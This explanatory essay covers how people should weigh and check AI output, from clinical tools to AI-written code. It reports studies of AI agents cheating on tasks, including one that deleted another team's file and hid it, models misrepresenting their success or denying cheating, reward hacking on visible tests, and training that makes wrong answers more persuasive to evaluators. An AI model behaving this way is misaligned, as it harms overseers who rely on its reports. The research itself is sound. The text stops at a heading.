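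A hospital with a few hundred checked measurements can estimate a sensible weight for its tool. For a clinician with a new tool and no such record, averaging its numerical estimate with her own is a reasonable starting point, unless she has strong evidence that one of the two is much better. She can't average verdicts such as "bleed" and "no bleed", so she has to choose one or escalate, unless she and the tool both state probabilities.

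### Giving the model a constant weight

The right weight also changes from case to case if the reviewer has private information, meaning relevant facts that the model doesn't have. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people ignore this and always combine their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights.

The weight you give your own judgment should depend on whether you have relevant information that the model lacks. For example, an algorithm might predict that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager has a vague feeling that it will sell 120, so she averages the two figures and orders 110. The next week the algorithm again predicts 100, but she knows that a festival will bring about 60 extra sales, so she predicts 160. She averages the figures again and orders 130. She should have stayed near 100 in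 the first week and ordered about 160 in the second.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm had used reduced the error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. In a third, the researchers taught people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and the error fell by 34%. The effects may differ in size for experienced professionals, but both remedies are easy to try.

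*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the second remedy with a model and experiments on students and online workers. It compares asking people for their own forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. Asking for the adjustment led to more accurate predictions because people who make a whole forecast have to process the public data again, and do so inconsistently. The model predicts no advantage for a perfectly consistent forecaster, and a smaller one for people who judge their private information erratically. A hospital could apply this by asking the clinician how much the fall and the blood thinner should change the tool's probability, instead of whether she thinks there is a bleed.

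### Testing whether a person adds information

Reviewers may believe they have useful private information when they don't. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose a test for this. Suppose a doctor sees many pairs of patients whose X-rays are identical, and one patient in each pair has a collapsed lung. If she picks out the ill patient more often than chance would allow, she must know something that the X-ray doesn't show.

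Real X-rays are never identical, so the researchers look for groups of cases in which the predictions of every algorithm in a chosen set have at most a negligible covariance with the true outcome. They then test whether the person's judgments covary with the outcome within such a group. If so, a simple formula based on her judgments will predict better in that group than any of the algorithms. Its squared error will be lower by at least four times the square of the covariance between her judgments and the outcome.

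Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no algorithm can tell which. An algorithm can then do no better than give every patient a 50% probability of illness, for a squared error of 0.25. If a doctor is right about 70% of both the ill and the healthy patients, her judgments have a covariance of 0.10 with the truth. Using them reduces the error by 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, to 0.21. The formula gives a probability of 70% to patients she judges ill and 30% to those she judges healthy, so it uses her judgment without treating it as certain.

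The researchers applied the test to 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Across all the X-rays, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in a group of 148 patients (29.6%), every algorithm reported a collapse for everyone, while the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients. On the study's correlation measure, all three radiologists beat every algorithm in this group.

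That does not mean the radiologists should have overridden the algorithms. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist would have cleared 18 healthy patients and 17 ill ones, the second 20 and 29, and the third 8 and 7. Using the first or third radiologist's answers instead of the algorithms' would have added one correct answer, while using the second's would have lost nine. The radiologists' judgments were informative, but two barely reached the break-even point and one fell short. The comparison may also favour them, because the correct answers were set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share their habits.

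*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) had applied an earlier version of the test to emergency doctors and a risk score for gastrointestinal bleeding. According to Alur and colleagues, it found that the doctors had information the score lacked, even though the score was more accurate overall. A positive result depends on which algorithms the researchers compare, and a better model may later pick up what the current ones miss. The test also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. A hospital could still use the test to learn where a clinician's opinion is worth collecting, provided she records it for every case and someone later establishes the outcome.

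### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early synthesis of experiments on people working with AI. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The review reported differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

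| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Same, tasks of creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI usually helped people, but the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Two tasks with the same experimental design illustrate the role of relative ability. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A weaker judge also needs to be very selective about when to insist on her own answer, because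 the AI is right more often than she is when they disagree.

The overall loss varied over time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But newer evidence does not suggest that the problem has gone away. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

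AI agents did nearly all the searching, selection and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and its creators checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. But its result is close to that of the earlier, conventional review. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that the division of labour was the cause.

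Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study gave people 30 cases in one session without practice or feedback, so they had no way to learn when the AI fails.

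Human-AI combinations scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, compared with the better of the two alone, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap, but feedback is a plausible explanation.

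### Advice and the search for information

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's own opinion as fixed, but the model's advice can affect how much she finds out for herself. A clinician who sees a low score may not look at the scan again or ask about medication.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse a mathematical model of a perfectly rational person who receives AI advice, decides how much further information to gather at a cost, and then acts. They measure the expected payoff of the final action, excluding the cost of gathering information. Advice can lower this payoff when three or more states of the world are possible, but never when there are only two, such as bleed or no bleed.

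In one example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, for which treatment has a payoff of 1, a 60% chance of a condition for which treatment is harmful, with a payoff of −3, and a 10% chance of a severe condition, for which treatment has a payoff of 3. Doing nothing has a payoff of 0. On these odds alone, treatment has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2, so a doctor without AI advice finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. Some kinds of advice make her confident enough to stop investigating, and her decisions are then worse on average, even though the advice is informative and she interprets it correctly. With four or more possible conditions, advice can also divert her attention from the distinctions that matter most. Making harmful advice more informative can lower the quality of decisions before it raises it.

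These theorems describe an ideal reasoner, not observed clinicians, and the two-state result depends on the kind of information cost the model assumes. Still, they show that good advice can lead people to make worse decisions even when they are neither lazy nor gullible. The doctor in the example saves effort, while the patient bears most of the harm from a worse decision. A hospital could counter this by requiring certain checks regardless of the tool's score.

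It could also have the tool withhold its advice in some cases, so that the clinician has to investigate them herself. In an experiment on personal finance decisions, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that people who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice they did get when the AI withheld it in some cases, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. People who did not consider themselves expert tended to accept less. The advice was sound throughout and the researchers withheld it at random, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would respond to a model that withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong.

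## Which signs of a good answer can be relied on

A hospital can require a few checks on every scan, but no reviewer can check everything, so she has to choose which recommendations to examine more closely. She will base that choice partly on signs such as confident wording, good reasons, the same answer when the question is repeated, or the model's good record. These signs of a right answer can be ranked by cue validity, just as take-the-best ranks the signs of a large city.

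### Validity when most answers are right

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gives a fluent explanation for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The reviewer also has an independent check (a test that does not depend on the model), which is passed by 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| What the reviewer knows | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
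|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's overall accuracy | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Fluent explanation | 720 | 170 | 81% |
| No fluent explanation | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Passed the independent check | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Failed the independent check | 40 | 160 | 20% |

The fluent explanation is barely better than a worthless cue, although its validity of 0.81 is close to the 0.85 of the football team in the city example. A worthless cue picks the larger of two cities half the time, so its validity there is 0.5. Here a worthless cue has a validity of 0.80, because anyone who accepts answers at random is right as often as the model is. The fluent explanation raises that by one percentage point and the independent check by 15.

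A more direct measure is the ratio of a sign's frequency among right answers to its frequency among wrong ones. This ratio is 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, for the explanation and 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for the check. As with a second judge's opinion, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by this ratio, so passing the check raises them from 4:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

A reviewer can also learn from a missing sign. An answer that fails the check is wrong 80% of the time, so the reviewer should override it if the question is yes-or-no and both kinds of error are equally bad. An answer without a fluent explanation is still right 73% of the time, so the lack of one is at most a reason to look again.

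A reviewer is unlikely to learn the difference between the two signs from everyday experience. Of the 890 answers with a fluent explanation, 720 are right, so if she trusts fluency, she will usually find that the answer was right. To learn that fluency is a nearly worthless sign, she would have to collect the wrong answers and count how many also had fluent explanations.

### Stated confidence

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes two properties of the confidence a model reports in its answers. Confidence is sensitive if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the paper's example, a model reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who knew this pattern could identify every error.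 A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer decide which answers to check.

Servajean and Servajean measured the sensitivity of confidence ratings in three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. A model that is better at a task also has better evidence for its confidence. To compare the models fairly, the researchers divided the sensitivity of each model's confidence by the sensitivity that its answers made possible. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflected all the available evidence.

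In every task, all three models' confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the ratio was always below 1. Mistral's ratio also varied between tasks, and in the last task the model used almost exclusively two points of the five-point scale. A reviewer therefore can't assume that "very confident" means the same thing across different kinds of questions. These were short classification tasks, and the ratios may differ for newer models or for long reports.

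Confidence ratings can help a reviewer choose which answers to check, even when the ratings are imperfect. Suppose the model in the invented example marks 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones as "high confidence". The answers marked "high confidence" are right 90% of the time. The other 380 of the 1,000 answers contain 140 of the 200 errors, so the reviewer could examine 70% of the errors by checking 38% of the answers.

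### Persuasive explanations

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

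If both figures are percentage points, a tool that is right more than 62% of the time would still help laypeople on average. At 80%, it would add about six points (0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 21). Explanations can therefore raise average accuracy by persuading people to follow a tool that is usually right, even if they are not a valid cue, but they don't help patients whose cases the tool gets wrong.

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. But physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view.

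The content of an explanation can be useful to experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one image. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, which had little or no explanation. Some of the 7.2-point difference may come from slightly more accurate advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not.

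Length probably doesn't explain the benefit, because another group saw five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, which took slightly more words, and did about as well as the radiologists without AI. That group also had worse advice, though, since GPT-4's first choice was right in only 13 cases in that format. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist specific claims to compare with the image, and she benefits by making those comparisons. A reader who can't make them can judge the reasoning only by its fluency.

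### Repeated answers

A reviewer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up over repeated tries, so a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

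This test measures how dependable a model is, but it doesn't show whether an answer the model repeats is more likely to be right, which is what a reviewer wants to know. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that interpret satellite images, provides some evidence on this. Each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and right once or twice on 13.

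Its single answers were right 89% of the time. If it gave the same wrong answer each time to the 20 questions it always missed, then an answer it repeated three times was right in 193 of 213 cases, or 91%, which is only two points higher. The gain is larger if some of those wrong answers differed from one another. Inconsistency was more informative, since only 59% of its answers were right on the 13 questions it sometimes got right and sometimes missed.

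Four of the six leading models had more questions they always missed than questions they sometimes missed. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is less accurate, sometimes missed 83 questions and always missed 50. Asking a question again therefore exposes many of a weak model's errors, but a strong model more often repeats its errors.

### Agreement between models

The value of asking a second model, rather than the same model twice, depends on how far the two models' errors overlap, just as it does for a reviewer and a model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The weaker models' votes may explain part of that gap, but a majority vote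 can't correct a mistake that most of the models make.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The average of three equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation *r* has (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast. That is 85% for the three models and 47% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

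Choosing models from different companies may not make their agreement much more reliable. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 small models, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than between unrelated models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more overlap between related models and between more accurate ones. If more accurate models continue to share more errors, agreement will become a weaker sign of a good answer as models improve.

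Some of these shared errors may be faults in the questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, including one that refers to a missing figure and another whose correct option is garbled. Good models will be marked wrong together on such questions. But faulty answer keys explain only a little of the overlap in the small models' errors. An audit flagged 5.5% of those questions, and removing them changed the average shared error by about 5%.

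Disagreement between models is easier to interpret. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, so the reviewer knows she has something to check.

### The model's record

A model's record gives the odds that an answer is right before any other sign is considered. An answer that passes the independent check from the invented example has a 99% chance of being right if it comes from a model that is right 95% of the time, but only an 88% chance if the model is right 60% of the time. However, the record is the same for every answer a model gives, so it can't be used to tell that model's good answers from its bad ones.

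AI agents' track records differ enormously in some respects, such as how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes these cheating rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates matter to a reviewer because cheating can make unfinished work look finished, though they don't measure how often an agent makes errors.

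A model's cheating record may not apply to the developer's next release. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, cheated in 8.0%. The UK's AI Security Institute saw steadier results in its tests of hacking skills. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences that could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's explanation that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, and not only on its capability. The reviewer can therefore reasonably use an older model's record as a first guess about a new one, but should replace it with new results as soon as she has some.

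### Learning a record from experience

A reviewer without published figures on a model's record might hope to learn it by using the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In the first three of their four experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, most of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

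On the first four questions, the assistant always argued for the right answer for some students and always for the wrong one for others. In the first two experiments, some students had an assistant that was right half the time. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

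| Fifth question | Student learned the correct answers | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | no | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about, and right | yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure about, and right | no | 38% | 48% |

Students adjusted to the assistant's record only if they learned the correct answers. When they didn't, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Trust began high and fell only when there was evidence of mistakes. In the second experiment, students who never learned the answers rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed its advice just as much.

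A good record also misled students. In the third row of the table, the students had been about 95% confident in the right answer, but two thirds of them gave it up after the assistant gave four correct answers and then a wrong one.

The participants were students who had only a handful of conversations, on questions chosen because people find them hard. A professional who sees hundreds of cases and learns how they turned out may do better. The assistant had also been told to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant that happens to be wrong. Its arguments mattered, because in the third experiment a conversation persuaded 42% of students, while a one-line hint with no reasons persuaded 17%.

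### Signs that respond to the reviewer

The football cue will stay about as valid however many people use it, because guessing a city's size does not affect whether it has a team. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules succeed mainly in settings like this, and fail where other agents compete and respond. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*.

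Their reply draws on a computer tournament in which ten strategies played one another in 969 kinds of game. They argue that simple rules may be especially useful because opponents are so hard to predict. One such rule is to choose the action that would have the best average payoff if the opponent moved at random. This answers part of Sterelny's objection, but the players met only once, so no opponent could learn which signs a player relied on.

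A model trained on human approval can learn to give answers that people like, whether or not the answers are correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards accuracy if the raters can tell which answers are right, but it also rewards fluency, a confident tone or agreement with the raters' own views if they judge partly by those.

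Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in 2024, with evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer. After this kind of training, the share of the model's wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks, although the model had not become more accurate. The size of the effect may differ for today's models and training methods. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list the signs most likely to mislead people, including expert-sounding phrasing, citations, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading their students.

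When no answer is clearly right, people can also reward signs that have little to do with accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants most often (in 40% of choices) wanted to consult the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. They may sensibly have wanted to hear the other side, but a model trained on such choices could learn to present any recommendation in terms of the user's values.

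If 95% of a model's right answers show a sign and its accuracy stays at 80%, the sign loses validity as more of the wrong answers show it too.

| Wrong answers that show the sign | All answers that show it, out of 1,000 | Chance that such an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 95% |
| 50% | 860 | 88% |
| 80% | 920 | 83% |
| 95% | 950 | 80% |

To the reviewer, the model seems to improve, because more of its answers look good. She can detect the problem only by checking whether a sample of the answers is right. If the sign becomes more common but the share of right answers does not rise, the sign is losing its validity.

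### Signs that are costly to fake

A sign remains valid if it is much harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. A model can use a confident tone or list references just as easily when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented. A reference is better evidence once the reviewer has looked it up. If she finds the case and it contains the passage the answer relies on, the model can't have invented the reference, though its interpretation of the law may still be wrong.

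A model's account of its own conduct is another sign that takes little effort to produce. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

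A mathematical proof that a program can check is very hard to fake, because the program rejects any false step, however persuasive it sounds. The reviewer only has to check that the proof is of the statement she asked about. Most tests are easier to pass without doing the work, especially if the model can see them. In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

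A sign that is hard to fake is most useful to a busy reviewer if it is also quick to check. A CT tool that reports a bleed can mark the location, and the clinician can look there in seconds. If the tool reports no bleed, she would have to read the whole scan to confirm it, because there is no location to mark. The tool can therefore do least to support a report of no bleed, which is the report that could do the most harm if wrong.

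## Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers can check AI output more easily than most reviewers because they can run it, whereas a clinician can't try a treatment on a copy of her patient. If an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps) writes the refund calculator for an online shop, the reviewer can enter a returned order of £50 and see within a second whether the program pays back £50. If a fault turns up later, she can usually restore the previous version.

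Feedback is fast only for faults that somebody tests for, and others may stay hidden until a customer complains. Restoring the old code doesn't recover money the shop has paid out or data the program has deleted.

Agents also write more code than people can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per 1,000 lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Better code needs fewer comments, so this doesn't prove that reviewers had become careless. But the paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". However, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers,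 in which the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

### Four shortcuts and when they work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All were regular users, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer read and approved every line. Many others relied on four heuristics when they reviewed finished work:

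- the agent's plan shows what it actually did;
- code that passes its tests is correct;
- skimming is enough to reveal problems;
- it is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory.

The study did not measure how often these shortcuts led to mistakes, so judging their ecological rationality takes other evidence.

Developers often agree on a written plan with the agent before it starts. One of them said of the finished work, "I just look at the plan". Reading the plan is an easy way to catch a misunderstanding. If the plan includes "refund the list price", a reviewer who knows that the shop issues discount codes can correct it before the agent writes any code. But reading the plan can replace reading the code only if the plan settles every important decision and the agent follows it. Another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project,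 forget it hours later, and decide differently elsewhere. A plan becomes a less reliable guide to the result the longer an agent works alone, though most participants gave their agents small tasks, which leave less room for such inconsistencies.

The second heuristic saves the most reading, because test results are much shorter than code. However, a test checks only the cases it includes. The refund program could pass every test with full-price orders and still pay £50 to a customer who had paid £40 with a discount code. Shen and her colleagues give figures that indicate how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks with tests that people have screened for fairness. Stronger tests written by other researchers rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 patches (proposed changes to the code) that had passed the original tests. The true share of faulty patches may be lower,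 because some of the stronger tests demand more than the task did, or higher, because stronger tests can also miss faults.

Several of the developers pointed out that passing tests are good evidence if someone who knows the requirements has written or checked them. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, so the tests are not an independent check.

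Tests of a program's output also can't detect code that works but is hard to maintain. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for new functions that repeat what a project's existing functions already do. A programmer may later fix a bug in one copy and overlook the other. For each change, the researchers recorded the highest similarity in meaning between a new function and an existing one. This score averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The agents' average was 1.87 times as high, but that doesn't mean they produced 1.87 times as many duplicates. The comparison covers 617 changes to a single project, crewAI.

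Huang and colleagues also analysed review comments on 3,858 changes to Python projects and found that reviewers expressed less anger and disgust about agents' changes than about people's. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but polite comments don't show that the reviewers missed the duplicates.

Skimming, the third heuristic, works for faults that show on the surface, such as a missing file or a function that serves no purpose. One developer looked at the name and inputs of every new function and asked the agent whether each doubtful one was needed. Skimming fails when each line looks reasonable but the change causes a fault elsewhere in the program. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Only 46.1% of the bugs in open-source projects and 22.8%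 of those in a large company's own code were visible in the changed lines, so even a careful reviewer who reads only those lines will miss most of the bugs.

Complexity makes a quick reading even less reliable. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed revisions. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that greater complexity led the developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

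The fourth heuristic applies exactly when the reviewer cannot judge the code. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". He was right not to override the agent's choices, because changes by someone who doesn't know Go would probably make the code worse. But he could also have tested the feature further, asked a Go programmer, or done without the feature.

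Deferring is reasonable in such a case if the agent is better than the reviewer at this kind of code, if she can test the result without understanding how it works, and if a mistake would be easy to undo. The first condition probably held, because Go is a widely used language. A feature that changes how a page looks would meet the other two, but one that handles passwords would not, because it can work for honest users and still let an attacker in.

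The heuristic fails when the code is unfamiliar to both the developer and the agent, for example when a new employee uses an agent to change her company's 20-year-old billing system. Asking a second agent may not help. One developer had more confidence in a result when two agents gave similar answers, but both agents may rely on the same misleading information. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model that Yang and colleagues examined approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models accepted this without checking.

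### What AI reviewers catch

Many teams now have a second agent review the code that the first one writes. Yang and colleagues turned their collection of bugs into a benchmark, CRBugBench, to find out whether agents could review code without people. It has 1,800 tasks, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from the company's own code. In each task, an agent reviews the change that originally introduced a bug, without being told that there is one. The agent ranks its comments by severity and is counted as catching the bug if one of the top five describes it.

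The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs. It cost about $3 and took about ten minutes per change. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6. Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on the company's code. Fewer of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, but this explained only a fifth of the gap. The company's code was also absent from the models' training data, which may have included much of the open-source code.

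Several features of a change or a bug affected an agent's chances of catching the bug. The table shows the factor by which each one multiplied the odds for open-source bugs, with the others held constant.

| Feature | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Bug visible in the changed lines | × 2.62 |
| Severe bug | × 1.91 |
| More kinds of files in the change | × 0.80 |
| More changed lines (one standard deviation on a log scale) | × 0.59 |
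| Change that fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | × 0.52 |
| Bug that affects usability instead of function | × 0.45 |

For example, an agent that catches 60% of a certain kind of bug when it is not visible in the changed lines would catch about 80% of otherwise similar bugs that are visible there. To explain the result for bug fixes, Yang and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

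Human reviewers had found half of the open-source bugs before the change became part of the program, and the other half came to light later. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The agent's errors were therefore correlated with the reviewers' errors, although it still caught most of the bugs they had missed.

The paper reports that people and the agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The figure for people is 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed, so it isn't a measured catch rate. The agent caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, which adds 32.1 points. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and we can't tell from the benchmark how many of the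 comments that didn't identify a known bug were right.

### Private information about a project

CRBugBench gives some idea of what private information a human reviewer has. The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of their attempts, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. To recognise a bug, a reviewer has to know what the program should do, and much of that knowledge may not be in the code. The programmer at the online shop may know that the finance department excludes delivery charges from refunds, or that an old warehouse system can't process an order number with more than eight digits.

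*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) supports this with a small experiment in which AI reviewers checked five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much the bug involved a field's unstated conventions. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate (to estimate a value between two known ones). In all five reviews, the AI reviewer instead questioned whether the data were sorted, and declared the function correct.

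A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first at the parts of a change that depend on facts the agent did not have. If she knows that refunds exclude delivery charges but the code includes them, this is close to a broken-leg case. She can then write the rule into the project's instructions or add a test for it, so that she doesn't have to remember it when she reviews the next agent's work.

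Compared with the agents in CRBugBench, human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, with 2.7 times the odds, and worse at catching severe bugs. They may know which parts of a program their colleagues find confusing or expect to change soon. An agent is more useful for checking every line for crashes, which people find boring.

### AI reviewers that notice a defect and accept it

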